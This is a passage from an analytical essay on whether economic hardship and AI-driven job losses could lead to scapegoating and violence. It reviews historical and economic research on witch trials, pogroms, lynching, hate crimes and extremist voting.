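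People may also blame someone who has nothing to do with AI. In *Displacing blame over the ingroup's harming of a disadvantaged group*, Rothschild, Landau and colleagues varied what they told people about the cause of working-class Americans' suffering and offered illegal immigrants as a possible culprit. They found that people can react to their own group's responsibility with outrage at a third party. Professionals who gain from AI while other workers lose might do the same.

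### When nobody seems to have made the decision

*Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026), an article in the *CTC Sentinel*, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, gives a different reason why people linked to AI could become targets. It divides grievances about AI into three domains.

- **Economic order:** workers lose jobs and the status their skills gave them, wealth collects in a few companies, and towns with data centres pay in water and electricity.
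- **State and institutional power:** governments fail to regulate AI, or use it to refuse benefits, watch people or choose military targets. Fear that AI will cause human extinction also belongs here, because it rests on the belief that governments will not act in time.
- **Social and personal fabric:** communities weaken and people lose their sense of identity, and some suffer direct harm. The article cites a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot.

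The accountability gap is common to all three. Research on political violence has long found that discontented people are more likely to act when they can name someone responsible. Veilleux-Lepage argues that when AI leaves them nobody to name, the blame can shift to visible people and to buildings, so a laboratory or power substation may become the target. If executives hire more guards, the danger may shift from them to researchers, and from company offices to the substations that supply them. Rapid change makes this worse, because retraining schemes, regulators and courts take years to adapt.

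The article offers a framework and does not test a hypothesis. Veilleux-Lepage says it doesn't predict how often violence will happen or when. He treats grievance as necessary for violence but not sufficient, which is his answer to the objection that so few aggrieved people have attacked anyone.

The central claim is plausible, and Rothschild's first experiment supports it, since people who heard that a harm had unknown causes blamed oil companies more. But the two incidents that open the article are weak evidence for it. The attackers targeted the head of OpenAI and an Indianapolis councillor who had just supported a data centre, so in both cases they seem to have chosen someone with real responsibility for something they opposed. A better test would compare harms that have a known decision-maker with similar harms that don't, to see whether people blame more bystanders when no decision-maker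 is known.

The gap is less specific to AI than the article suggests, because recessions also happen without anyone choosing them. People can be responsible even when it is hard to name one culprit. When software wrongly refuses a benefits claim, a minister may have approved the system, a company may have tested it badly and a manager may have ignored complaints. Each would deserve part of the blame, but the claimant would have trouble finding out how much.

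### If AI really did take the jobs

The most serious objection to the scapegoating argument is that AI cost these people their jobs, its makers are responsible for what it does to jobs, and blaming people for something they are responsible for is not scapegoating. If all three claims are true, anger at AI's makers in a downturn would be justified.

The first premise may be true, but it needs checking in each case. Suppose an insurer lays off 40 claims handlers and says that AI now does their work. If falling sales would have forced it to lay off 30 of them anyway, AI accounts for 10 of the layoffs.

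The second premise groups together people with very different roles. "The makers of AI" might mean a chief executive, an engineer, an investor or a receptionist. The premise also leaves out employers that bought the software to save on wages and governments that offered no retraining.

The third premise is nearly right, but people can be responsible for a harm and still receive far more blame than they deserve. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) proposes that people judge others by how much control they had over a harm, but that observers who already dislike someone tend to interpret the evidence in favour of blame. An unpopular billionaire may therefore get most of the blame for a decision that ten people made.

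Blame is fair if someone contributed to the harm, could reasonably have foreseen it and acted differently, and receives a punishment that suits their share. People rarely start by considering these conditions. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) point out that someone who notices a bad event feels upset before knowing who caused it, and that finding an explanation restores a sense of control. The need for an explanation can make people accept the first plausible culprit.

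The handlers can fairly blame the insurer for the loss of the 10 jobs, because it chose to replace its staff and could have foreseen that they would suffer. How much blame it deserves depends partly on whether it gave proper notice and severance pay. The company that sold the software also deserves some blame, especially if it advertised the product as a way to cut staff. A strike, a boycott or a campaign for a tax on automation would be a proportionate response. Firebombing the chief executive's house would be a serious crime but not scapegoating, because the chief executive helped cause the loss.

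**The researcher who never worked on the product.** If the handlers' neighbours hound a university scientist who uses AI to read X-rays, they are scapegoating her, because she did nothing to cause the layoffs and could not have prevented them. The case is less clear if she works in another department of the company that sold the software. She chose to join the company, and its success pays her salary. Her neighbours could reasonably criticise that choice, but it would be unfair to treat her as if she had fired the handlers.

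Voters who demand that the government punish an AI company for a slump that began in the banks are scapegoating it. This is true even if its executives had boasted for years that it would transform the labour market, though the boasts make the mistake easier to understand. If the slump had instead begun with a collapse in reckless AI investment, the executives and investors who took the risks would deserve blame, but most of the companies' engineers would not.

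Anger at the AI industry is therefore not always scapegoating, though some people linked to AI could still be blamed unfairly. The objection also weakens the comparison with the past, because the studies of persecution after bad harvests concern medieval Jewish communities, which did not cause the cold summers. If AI destroyed jobs on a large scale, workers who smashed the machines that replaced them would be a closer precedent.

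### Antisemitic versions

Veilleux-Lepage warns that antisemitic conspiracy theories can absorb resentment of AI companies' wealth. These theories can build on the fact that several heads of leading AI companies are Jewish, then falsely claim that these executives act for Jews as a group or that Jews planned the job losses. A Jewish teacher has no more influence over an insurer's layoffs than any other teacher. Glaeser describes the same mistake, in which people hear a true story about a few individuals and conclude that the whole group is evil.

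Old beliefs of this kind seem to return easily in hard times. Kofta (2011) reports that when Poles search Google more for information about a crisis, they also search more for information about Jews. Searches alone don't show what people think, but the pattern fits the survey results from Poland.

Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* describes AI-driven extremism as a distinct worldview that can lead to violence on its own, whereas Veilleux-Lepage also expects existing ideologies to take up anger about AI. If he is right, some victims of the resulting violence would have no connection to the AI industry, and a count of attacks on AI companies and their staff would miss them.

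## Failed harvests and persecution

The best evidence that economic shocks make persecution more likely comes from farming societies, where one cold or wet summer could leave nearly everyone poorer. Economists have compared weather records with witch trials in early modern Europe, murders of supposed witches in Tanzania, and attacks on Jews from the Middle Ages to the 1920s. Several found more persecution after bad years, but others found no link or more persecution in good years, and their results help explain when hardship leads to persecution.

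### Cold decades and witch trials

Europe's courts held most of their witch trials between about 1520 and 1700, during a cold period known as the Little Ice Age. Temperatures were about one degree Celsius lower than in earlier centuries, and crops failed more often. *Witchcraft, Weather and Economic Growth in Renaissance Europe* (Oster, 2004) examined whether the overlap was a coincidence by comparing the number of trials in each decade with the weather. It covered 11 regions, including Scotland, Finland, Geneva and Hungary, between 1520 and 1770.

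She measured each region's trials against its own average. When a decade was one standard deviation colder than usual, trials were about 0.2 standard deviations more common. If a region averaged 20 trials a decade with a standard deviation of 15, a decade that cold would have about three more. The link held when she compared regions within the same decade. In Geneva, where yearly records survive, trials were more common after three cold years, although that result could be due to chance.

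Many people at the time thought witches could ruin a harvest. Early medieval churchmen had dismissed the idea that anyone could raise a storm, but by the 1480s the *Malleus Maleficarum*, the main manual for witch-hunters, had a chapter on how witches stirred up hail and lightning. After an unusually cold May in 1626, peasants in the German town of Zeil called for more prosecutions.

Temperature and a simple time trend together explain only 8 to 12 per cent of the variation in trials, so most of the difference between decades must have other causes or reflect gaps in the records. The weather data are also crude, because Oster had to use English winters for Scotland and Russian winters for Finland and Estonia, and a hard winter is only a rough guide to the summer in which crops grew. Grouping the data by decade can also match trials with cold weather that came after them, as when a trial in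 1561 is counted alongside a cold summer in 1568.

Oster's article greatly overstates the number of people executed for witchcraft in Europe, putting it as high as one million. In *Witch Trials*, Leeson and Russ (2017) put the consensus among historians at 100,000 to 110,000 people tried between about 1400 and 1750. Courts executed about half of them, so the true death toll is probably around 50,000. The mistake doesn't affect Oster's statistics, which rest on trials in local records.

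### Drought, flood and murder in Tanzania

Miguel studied 67 villages in Meatu, a poor farming district in western Tanzania, where officials on each village council recalled the droughts, floods, epidemics and murders of 1992 to 2002. They reported 65 murders of supposed witches and 68 other murders. The supposed witches were nearly all elderly women, and relatives usually killed them.

A village had extreme rainfall, meaning a drought or a flood, about one year in six. In 2001, the only year with household figures, incomes were about 25 per cent lower in the affected villages. Witch murders were twice as common in years of extreme rainfall as in other years. Other murders were no more common, so a general breakdown of law and order can't explain the increase.

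People in the district believe that witches can cause both bad weather and illness. If relatives killed these women mainly to blame someone for a misfortune, murders should have risen after epidemics of diseases such as cholera and measles as well as after bad weather. If they killed because their households had become poorer, murders should have risen only after bad weather, which cut incomes. Epidemics did not lower average incomes, and witch murders were no more common in epidemic years. Miguel concludes that lost income explains the killings better than a search for scapegoats.

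The test concerns what sets off the killings, and the women were scapegoats whatever the answer. An elderly woman in a poor household eats but earns little, so killing her saves her relatives money, and a sincere belief that she is a witch may make it easier for them to do it. But the killings don't fit well with the idea that families were simply trying to avoid starvation, because even poor households could afford maize and nearly half the killings came between May and July, when food from the new harvest was arriving.

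The epidemic test is also weaker than it looks, because it can't rule out an effect three-quarters as large as that of extreme rainfall. The estimated effect of an epidemic is close to zero, but the margin of error runs from about 0.08 fewer witch murders per village each year to about 0.065 more. The estimate for extreme rainfall is 0.085 more.

In 2004, interviewers asked 182 people in the district what crimes witches were usually accused of before an attack. About 95 per cent mentioned causing a death, 5 per cent mentioned drought, and nobody mentioned floods. If deaths provoke most accusations, epidemic years should have had the most attacks, but they did not, and Miguel cannot fully explain why. Families may hold a grievance about a death for years, and a bad harvest may affect when they act on it.

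The data depend on memories up to ten years old, although the officials' reports of drought and flood matched the district's one rainfall station fairly well. When Miguel compared villages only with others in the same year, the estimate fell from 0.085 to 0.056 extra murders, and the lower figure could be due to chance. Some of that fall is expected, because the worst floods hit the whole district at once, so this comparison discards them.

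### Cold summers and attacks on Jews

Anderson and colleagues studied far more cases, with a record of 1,366 persecutions. Of these, 821 were expulsions, in which the authorities ordered Jews to leave a city, and 545 were pogroms, or violent mass attacks. The dates come from the *Encyclopaedia Judaica*, and the temperatures from a reconstruction that uses tree rings, ice cores, pollen and old documents. For each five-year period, they compared the chance of a persecution with the average growing-season temperature in the previous five years. They looked at several summers together because peasants could survive one bad harvest, but after two or three they might have to eat the grain they needed for sowing.

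In an ordinary five-year period, about 20 out of 1,000 cities with a Jewish community would persecute it. Five summers that were on average a third of a degree colder would raise that number to between 30 and 35.

The risk adds up if the cold continues. At 2 per cent every five years, about 183 of the 1,000 cities would see at least one persecution in half a century. At 3 per cent, about 263 would, though the other 737 would get through fifty cold years without one. This calculation, from an earlier draft by Anderson and colleagues, shows why a small change in risk mattered a great deal to a family deciding where to live.

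The effect of a cold spell is smaller if the researchers leave out the expulsions of Jews from Spain in 1492 and Portugal in 1497. Each was a single royal decision that appears in the data as expulsions from many cities at once. Historians usually explain the Spanish decision by religion and the unification of the country, not by the weather. Without these expulsions, a cold spell raises the risk from 2 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, which would mean 25 persecutions instead of 20 among the 1,000 cities.

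The researchers also checked whether later weather predicted earlier persecutions. A cold summer cannot cause a pogrom that has already happened, so such a link would mean something else was driving the pattern. They found no such link. They also found that wheat cost more in cold years, which supports the idea that cold weather led to persecution by damaging harvests.

Other checks gave weaker support. In an analysis that used single years instead of five-year blocks and compared cities only with others in the same year, the effect was no longer distinguishable from chance. The temperature reconstruction also has only 32 points for all of Europe, so the temperatures for the 936 cities are estimates interpolated between those points. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size could easily be half the headline figure.

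### How strong states protected a minority

Medieval rulers had a financial reason to protect Jews. The Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, so kings and princes licensed Jews to do it and taxed the profits heavily. Borrowers therefore saw Jewish lenders as agents of the king. After a run of bad harvests, borrowers could not repay, and peasants and nobles had a motive to attack the lenders or demand their expulsion. The ruler, who was also short of money, might be tempted to seize the lenders' property himself.

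A ruler with soldiers and other sources of revenue could resist all this, so Anderson and colleagues expected cold weather to raise the risk of persecution more in weak states. They used an index that scores each region on whether it had a government above tribal level, whether that government was local or foreign, and how much of the territory it controlled. One degree of cooling raised the five-year risk of persecution by about 4.5 percentage points where the score was below average and by about 2.2 points elsewhere. Cold also seemed to raise the risk more where the soil around a city was poor for wheat, but that difference was less reliable.

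Harvests in France had been disastrous since 1315. In 1320, a peasant movement known as the Shepherds' Crusade attacked royal castles around Paris and in Normandy, then moved south and attacked Jews in Toulouse, Albi and other towns. The king protected the Jews where he could, but massacres happened where his authority was weak.

The researchers found no evidence that Jews were safer where a ruler's power was restricted or where the law protected property. A government that could keep order and had a reason to do so did help. Such protection lasts only as long as the government wants to provide it, and in the twentieth century the German state used its strength to murder Jews.

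The effect of cold weather on the persecution of Jews disappeared after about 1600. Better trade in grain probably helped, since cold summers raised wheat prices less after 1600 than before. Declining prejudice doesn't seem to explain the change. Insulting woodcuts of Jews remained common in Germany until 1800, and French writers went on publishing antisemitic treatises. Spain and Portugal had no open Jewish communities left to persecute, but that doesn't explain the change elsewhere.

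The researchers also credit stronger states with reducing persecution. England readmitted Jews in the 1650s, while its government was growing, and ignored a petition to expel them in 1660. In France, Cardinal Richelieu protected Portuguese Jews living outwardly as Catholics because he valued them as merchants and financiers. Before 1600, German cities had about 8 persecutions for every 1,000 years that a Jewish community lived in one of them. Afterwards they had just over 1, while the rate in Poland stayed at about 3. The worst massacres of the seventeenth century came during an uprising against Polish rule in Ukraine, at the edge of the Polish state's control.

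However, Germany is an awkward case for this explanation, because much of it outside Prussia remained divided into small states. Most of these states have no records of tax revenue, the usual measure of a state's strength, so nobody can test the explanation directly there. The evidence from witch trials is mixed. In six countries with tax data, Leeson and Russ found that governments with higher revenue per head tried fewer people for witchcraft, but the link disappeared once they adjusted the number of people tried for population.

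### Witch trials that followed religion or money

Ordinary people commonly believed in witches long before the great witch hunts. In 1258 Pope Alexander IV had to issue a rule to prevent prosecutions, so they evidently wanted trials and the Church refused. Leeson and Russ think the Reformation changed the Church's position. Once Catholics and Protestants had to compete for followers, each could use witch trials to show that it was better at protecting people from the Devil. In 1628 residents of Protestant Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches because nearby Catholic towns were already doing so.

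To test this, they collected records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. They measured religious competition by counting 424 battles in Europe's wars of religion. Germany, where the Reformation began, accounts for 38 per cent of the people tried. Spain, Italy, Portugal and Ireland together account for about 6 per cent, and the Catholic Church faced little competition in the first three. Each extra battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8 per cent more people tried, or 3 per cent more when they compared each country only with itself over time.

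They then added Oster's own weather data. Colder decades had somewhat more trials, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A one-standard-deviation rise in the number of battles went with 27 to 46 per cent more people tried, compared with 8 to 16 per cent for a one-standard-deviation fall in temperature. The economists say that this does not disprove the weather theory, because historical temperatures are hard to measure. They also averaged each country's data over ten years, which could easily hide the effect of a single local harvest failure.

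Hudson (2016) reached the opposite conclusion about weather in the working paper *Witch Trials*, using finer data on about 30,000 trials in 355 regions, year by year from 1500 to 1760. Trials were much more common when temperatures in the previous four years had been unusual. In Geneva, a one-degree departure from normal in each of those years would raise the expected number of trials from about one every two years to two a year. The link was strongest in north-western Europe, where farmland was often barely warm enough for grain.

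Some of Hudson's results fit poorly with the idea that hunger led to trials. Cold springs and summers came before more trials, as expected, but cold winters and autumns came before fewer, and grain prices generally made no difference. In the detailed version of the analysis, some measures of later weather were also associated with earlier trials, which suggests that the method may be picking up unrelated trends. More direct measures of the economy gave some support to the link with hardship. Countries had fewer trials when income per head was higher, and in England trials roughly doubled at the bottom of the business cycle.

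Hudson also found fewer trials in regions where armies were fighting. This makes it unlikely that the battles in Leeson and Russ's data led to trials simply by making people hungry. Fighting may have stopped courts from working in war zones, while religious rivalry encouraged trials in the towns around them.

Scotland gives the clearest evidence against a simple link between hardship and persecution. Christian (2017), in *Elites, Weather Shocks, and Witchcraft Trials in Scotland*, used records of 3,098 suspected witches between 1563 and 1727 and found more trials after warm years, which were good for farming. When the previous five years had been one standard deviation warmer, a county's chance of a trial rose by about four percentage points.

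The explanation is that prosecution was expensive and local elites bore most of the cost, since few suspects had property worth seizing. Scottish law required local landowners and merchants to gather evidence, get permission from the authorities in Edinburgh and hold a formal trial. In Aberdeen in 1596, imprisoning one suspect cost £20, which was 120 days' wages for a labourer earning 40 pence a day (there were 240 pence to the pound).

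If money was the obstacle, trials should have increased when the elites became richer. Christian found that trials increased when prices rose for wool and herring, exports that made money for landowners and merchants. The price of oats, which ordinary Scots grew to eat, made no clear difference. Good weather also had a stronger effect on trials in years of political crisis, and a weaker one in counties far from Edinburgh, where permission was harder to get.

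Years could pass between an accusation and a trial. In 1671 a court in Dumfries tried Janet Macmurdoch for harm she had supposedly done in 1664 and 1665, including the death of a child whose father had seized her animals over unpaid rent. A poor harvest might therefore have led to quarrels and accusations, and a later run of good harvests might have paid for the trials. Christian's data cannot test whether poor harvests led to accusations, because the records date the trials and not the quarrels. The weather data are also sparse. They come from the same 32-point reconstruction that Anderson and colleagues used, so neighbouring Scottish counties must often share a reading.

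Hard times may therefore have encouraged the kinds of persecution that cost little or brought in money. A crowd that looted a lender's house made a profit, and a king who expelled his creditors' community could keep what they left behind, whereas a Scottish trial cost money. This would explain why bad weather preceded pogroms in France and good weather preceded trials in Scotland. However, when Spain and Portugal are excluded, the link between cold and expulsions alone is small and only just distinguishable from chance.

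### Plague and political turmoil

The Black Death of 1348 was a far worse shock than any harvest failure, and many people accused Jews of causing it. In *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019) compared plague deaths with attacks on Jews city by city. They found that the plague made persecution more common across Europe as a whole, but that cities with higher death rates were less likely to persecute Jews, so the risk did not simply rise with the size of the disaster.

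They explain this by the majority's need for the minority, since a city that had lost half its people could not easily do without its remaining lenders and traders. The risk of persecution may therefore rise with a moderate shock and fall with an extreme one, which is another reason not to apply the results about cold summers to a severe depression. Among cities with similar death rates, persecution was more likely where people were more inclined to believe conspiracy theories about Jews.

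A plague is an unusual test, however, because it kills potential attackers as well as making people poorer. Survivors of the Black Death may have been too ill, frightened or few to organise a pogrom. A banking crisis does not cause mass death, so there is less reason to expect the same fall in the risk of persecution.

Politics also affected whether a shock led to violence. Irena Grosfeld, Seyhun Orcan Sakalli and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2020), in *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, studied pogroms in the Russian Empire and its borderlands between 1800 and 1927. Crop failures led to pogroms only when they coincided with political turmoil. Even then, the violence was concentrated in places where Jews dominated moneylending and the grain trade.

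The economists argue that this counts against scapegoating as a general explanation. If people had blamed Jews for every misfortune, pogroms should have followed crop failures everywhere, including in quiet years. Instead, borrowers and grain buyers seem to have attacked when they could no longer count on future dealings with Jewish lenders and traders. In peaceful times, a farmer who might need the same lender next spring had reason to leave him alone and ask for more time to pay, but during a revolution neither could be sure they would deal with each other again.

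### What carries over from harvests to other shocks

For an argument about modern recessions, these studies are most useful as evidence of when hardship led to persecution. The most consistent condition was an existing belief about who caused misfortune. Many parts of Tanzania are poor and suffer droughts, but about two-thirds of the country's reported witch killings happened in the western regions where the Sukuma people live, which have 12 per cent of the population. In Meatu, extreme rainfall increased witch killings mainly in villages where more people followed traditional religions.

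Where people believe in witches, economic shocks other than failed harvests can also lead to persecution. Miguel cites a press report from Mbuji-Mayi, a diamond-mining town in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where many people believed that children could be witches. After diamond prices dropped suddenly, families there put several hundred children out on the street. One press report is weak evidence, but a sudden drop in prices is more like the shocks modern economies suffer than a cold summer is.

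Weak protection was the next condition, and it can have causes other than a lack of police. Tanzanian police arrested 1,622 people in connection with witch killings during the 1970s and 1980s, but courts convicted only seven of them. Witnesses were scarce, partly because the killers were often the victims' relatives, and officials who pursued them risked appearing to side with the witches. A modern police force could protect the staff of an unpopular AI company far more easily than a medieval king could protect lenders in Toulouse, but only if its commanders and the politicians above them were willing.

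Persecution was also more likely when someone gained from it. People at the time claimed that those who owed money to Jews had urged on the attackers of 1320. In Europe's religious borderlands, clergy could gain followers by prosecuting witches, and in Tanzania, killing an elderly woman as a witch left a poor family with one fewer person to feed. This suggests that governments can sometimes reduce the danger without changing what people believe. Witch killings in South Africa's Northern Province fell sharply after the country introduced an old-age pension in the early 1990s, which made an elderly woman a source of income for her household. South Africa changed in many other ways then, so the pension may not have been the cause, but Miguel thinks regular payments to elderly women could reduce the killings in Tanzania too.

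## Recessions, prejudice and extremism in industrial economies

Researchers studying industrial countries can't use the weather as a proxy for economic hardship, so they compare prejudice and violence with unemployment, economic growth or banking crises. Recessions often coincide with other upheavals, which makes their effects harder to isolate. The results also depend on whether researchers count survey answers, votes, extremist groups or attacks.

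### Lynching and the price of cotton

In 1940, Hovland and Sears tested the frustration theory by comparing the number of Black people lynched in the American South each year from 1882 to 1930 with cotton prices and the Ayres index, an early measure of national economic activity. They found that lynchings were more common in bad economic years, which became one of the best-known findings in social science.

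The comparison can mislead because any two things that rise or fall over several decades will appear to be linked, even if neither affects the other. Lynchings became rarer as telephones spread, for example, but that doesn't show that telephones prevented lynchings. In 1946 another researcher, Mintz, removed the long-term decline from the lynching figures and found a much weaker link with the economy.

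Hepworth and West re-examined the question in 1988 with a better method. They used the past values of each series to predict the next year's value, then compared only the errors in those predictions. If lynchings were unexpectedly common in years when the economy was unexpectedly bad, a shared trend could not be the reason. They found no apparent link between lynchings and cotton prices, but a sizeable one between lynchings and the Ayres index.

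Green, Glaser and Rich (1998), in *From Lynching to Gay Bashing*, repeated the calculation and got a correlation of −0.42. Squaring a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, gives the share of variation in one series that goes with variation in the other, here about 18 per cent. They then changed one detail at a time.

| Version of the calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hepworth and West's method, 1882–1930 | −0.42 |
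| Leaving out the last ten years | −0.22 |
| Using the number of lynchings instead of its logarithm | −0.20 |
| Using growth in national output per person instead of the Ayres index | −0.17 |
| Continuing to 1938 | −0.13 |

On a logarithmic scale, a fall from 10 lynchings to 5 counts the same as a fall from 100 to 50, so the 1920s, when lynchings were rarer, had a large influence on the result. A correlation of −0.13 accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation.

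Lynchings fell in the early 1930s, when the Great Depression should have given the strongest support to the theory that economic hardship increases them. Output per person fell by 8.5 per cent between 1930 and 1931, and lynchings fell from 20 to 12. The next year output fell by another 15.4 per cent, and lynchings fell to 6. Hovland and Sears's data ended just before these declines.

This is good evidence against a simple rule that worse years bring more lynchings, but it doesn't prove that hardship had no effect. Something else may have been reducing lynchings in the 1930s faster than the Depression was increasing them. A single series for the whole South can't separate the two effects, but data tracking individual counties over time might.

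Green and colleagues also tested the theory on hate crimes, which are crimes motivated by traits such as the victim's race, religion or sexual orientation. They used monthly New York City police records from 1987 to 1995. Unemployment in the city fell to 4.3 per cent in 1988, climbed to 13 per cent in 1992 and then fell again. They compared the unemployment rate with hate crimes against Black, white, Jewish and Asian people and against gay men and lesbians, both in the same month and at delays of up to a year.

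That made 65 comparisons, of which about three should look significant by chance. Four did, and in two of those, higher unemployment went with fewer crimes. The records were clear enough to show some patterns, since crimes against Black people and crimes against white people tended to rise and fall together, which suggests attacks and reprisals. But the period covers only one rise and fall in unemployment in one city, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

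### Prejudice in surveys and everyday choices

Hate crimes are rare and extreme, so they may be a poor guide to how recessions affect ordinary prejudice. In *Reexamining the Link Between Economic Downturns and Racial Antipathy*, Bianchi, Hall and Lee (2018) looked for subtler signs of prejudice in four US studies. In the first, white Americans felt less warmly about Black people during downturns. It covered more than 30,000 white respondents from the 1960s to the early twenty-first century, according to Goizueta Business School's *Research Reveals Uptick in Hostility toward Black Americans during Tough Economic Times*.

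The second study used Project Implicit, a website where people can test their own biases. White visitors had more negative attitudes towards Black people in worse economic times, and during the Great Recession their attitudes worsened substantially in the states it hit hard. Visitors choose to use the site, so they may not represent the population. The other two studies avoid this problem by measuring what the public did. During downturns, Black musicians were less likely to have a hit and Black politicians were less likely to win a seat in Congress.

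*Tides and Prejudice*, a separate analysis, supports the first result. It combined answers to several questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, into one measure of white hostility towards Black people. Between 1979 and 2014, hostility was higher when unemployment was higher.

Johnston and Lordan (2016), in *Racial prejudice and labour market penalties during economic downturns*, found that self-reported prejudice in Britain increased most among highly skilled, middle-aged men who had jobs. When unemployment rose by one percentage point, the share of these men who reported prejudice rose by about four points. If the effect stayed constant, about 12 more of these men in every 100 would report prejudice after a three-point rise in unemployment.

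The wage gap between white and minority workers also widened by about 3 per cent for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, and the effects were again largest for highly skilled men. Johnston and Lordan attribute this to competition, since workers fear rivals with similar skills and fear them more when jobs are scarce. AI might also threaten the jobs of skilled men, so they could become hostile before many of them lose their jobs.

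These findings are more consistent than those of the hate-crime studies, but surveys can't easily distinguish new hostility from old hostility that people have become more willing to express. Someone who admits to prejudice during a recession may have held it for years.

### Hate crime in the Great Recession and after

Anderson, Crost and Rees (2020), in *Do economic downturns fuel racial animus?*, used a method similar to that of the weather studies. Before the recession, some American states depended more than others on manufacturing and real estate, which suffered especially badly after 2007. Because these differences already existed, changes in racial feeling during the recession could not have caused them. The states that depended most on these industries had the largest increases in Google searches for a common anti-Black slur and in hate crimes against Black people.

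These states may still have differed in another way that mattered. Barack Obama won the presidency during the recession, and white resentment of his victory may have been greater in some of these states.

Layoff notices give more precise timing. American law requires large employers to give 60 days' warning of a mass layoff. *Economic WARNings* (Bestenbostel and Peralta, 2021) uses more than 75,000 notices issued in 23 states between 2004 and 2020, and compares counties where employers had just issued a notice with other counties. Searches for racial slurs rose by about 1.3 per cent in the month of a notice. Searches for "weather" did not change, and future layoffs had no effect on earlier searches.

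Hate crimes also rose by an estimated 23 per cent. In 100 counties, this would mean about 27 hate crimes in the month of a notice instead of 22. But other calculations gave increases of only 1 to 5 per cent, so the larger figure is not reliable. Both effects had mostly faded within two months.

The workers named in these notices still had their jobs, so lost wages can't explain an immediate increase. If the result is right, news of layoffs can increase hostility by itself. This matters for AI because companies sometimes announce job cuts and name AI as the reason months before anyone leaves.

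Other American studies have less clear results. Ryan and Leeson, in *Hate Groups and Hate Crime*, compared US states from 2002 to 2008 and found more hate crime where unemployment was higher, but they considered the evidence weak. Police forces report hate crimes to the FBI voluntarily, and in those years the reports covered 83 to 89 per cent of the population. If a police force starts reporting more carefully during a recession, hate crime will seem to rise.

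*Adverse labor market outcomes and hate crimes* (2026), a preprint covering every state from 2000 to 2022, offers a possible explanation for the conflicting results. It found that hate crime fell slightly as unemployment rose to about 8 per cent, then increased as unemployment went higher. A study that covers only mild recessions could therefore find the opposite of one that covers severe recessions.

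On the preprint's main estimates, hate crime would be slightly lower if unemployment doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. Unemployment would have to reach about 11 per cent before hate crime was higher than at 5 per cent. Unemployment is rarely that high, so the estimates at that level depend on data from a few years after 2008 and from 2020, when the pandemic itself motivated some Americans to attack others.

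Two German studies reached different conclusions about violence after reunification. Krueger and Pischke (1997), in *A Statistical Analysis of Crime Against Foreigners in Unified Germany*, counted newspaper reports of attacks on foreigners in each county in the early 1990s. Attacks were more common in the former communist east and increased with distance from the old border. Once they allowed for whether a county was in the east, unemployment and wages made little difference.

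Falk, Kuhn and Zweimüller (2011) used monthly German police records and found more right-wing extremist crime in states with higher unemployment. The link was stronger for non-violent offences than for violent ones. They attributed most of the difference in this crime between eastern and western states to unemployment.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Eastern Germany had both higher unemployment and a different history, and county data from a single point in time can't easily separate their effects. The later study deserves more weight because it used panel data, though even in that study the link with unemployment is weaker for violence.

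### Extremist groups

The number of anti-government extremist groups in the United States rose from 132 in 2005 to 1,096 in 2013, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation that tracks them. The count includes advocacy groups, small political parties and militias such as the Oath Keepers, some of whose members took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

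Crost (2021), in *Economic Conditions and the Rise of Anti-Democratic Extremism*, compared 48 states over these years. When a state's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point more than in other states, it gained about two additional extremist groups. The average state had about 13 at the time. Only men's unemployment had this effect, as one would expect of a movement whose members are mostly men.

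The effect varied by state. Crost ranked the states by how often residents had searched for an anti-Black slur in 2004, before the recession. In the half with more searches, each percentage point of unemployment added about 2.8 groups. In the other half it added about 0.4, which could be chance. Unemployment also had no clear effect before 2009, the year Obama took office. The difference between the two halves is weakly established, but it fits the evidence from Tanzania, where droughts and floods led to witch killings mainly in villages that already held the relevant beliefs.

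Crost calculates that rising unemployment accounts for more than 60 per cent of the growth in groups between 2007 and 2010. That figure is less certain than the comparison between states. It assumes that a national recession would have the same effect as the one that produced extra groups in hard-hit states, but a national recession also changes politics in states where few people lose their jobs.

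The Center also counts groups, not members, so a militia that splits in two would look like growth. Such splits probably explain little of the increase, because the groups spread to new places. The average state had them in about 2 counties in 2005 and about 13 by 2013.

More hate groups do not necessarily mean more hate crimes. Ryan and Leeson found that the number of hate groups per person rose by 25 per cent between 2002 and 2008 while hate crimes per person fell slightly, with no reliable link between the two. But in such counts, a broken window and a bombing are one crime each. In 1995, two people from the anti-government movement bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people, an attack that would barely change an annual total.

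### Votes after a financial crisis

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) compares votes before and after financial crises, in which banks fail, suffer runs or need a state rescue. It covers 827 elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014.

In their data on extremist parties, which begin in 1919, far-right parties won on average about 6 per cent of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10 per cent in the five years after. When the economists allowed for growth and inflation, the increase was about 30 per cent, enough to raise a party's share from 6 per cent to just under 8. The effect remained when they left out the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis. In Norway, for example, the right-wing Progress Party won 3.7 per cent in 1985 and 13 per cent in 1989, two years after a banking crisis.

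Ordinary recessions had little or no effect on these votes. Severe slumps without a banking crisis, in which output per person shrank by almost 6 per cent a year on average, also had much smaller political effects than financial crises. This suggests that the deeper slumps that follow financial crises don't fully explain the difference. Street protests, including strikes and riots, also increased sharply after financial crises.

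The kind of slump therefore seems to matter more than its depth. This may be because a banking crisis looks like somebody's fault. Voters see governments rescue the banks that caused the trouble while other people lose their homes, and conclude that those in charge are incompetent or corrupt. A slump that follows a jump in oil prices may seem more like bad luck. If this is right, a crash in AI investment that spread to the banks would carry more political risk than an equally deep recession with no obvious culprit.

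The far right's gains usually don't last. Cohen-Setton, summarising the research for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reports that the effects are strongest in the first five years and that far-right votes are back near their historical average after ten. But governments elected in that time may pass laws that outlast their support.

Institutions also seem to affect how far voters move. Crost cites research which found that the Depression increased support for extremists mostly in countries with a short history of democracy. But Crost's own results come from the United States, one of the oldest democracies, so a long democratic tradition does not fully protect a country.

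### Whom people blamed for Covid-19

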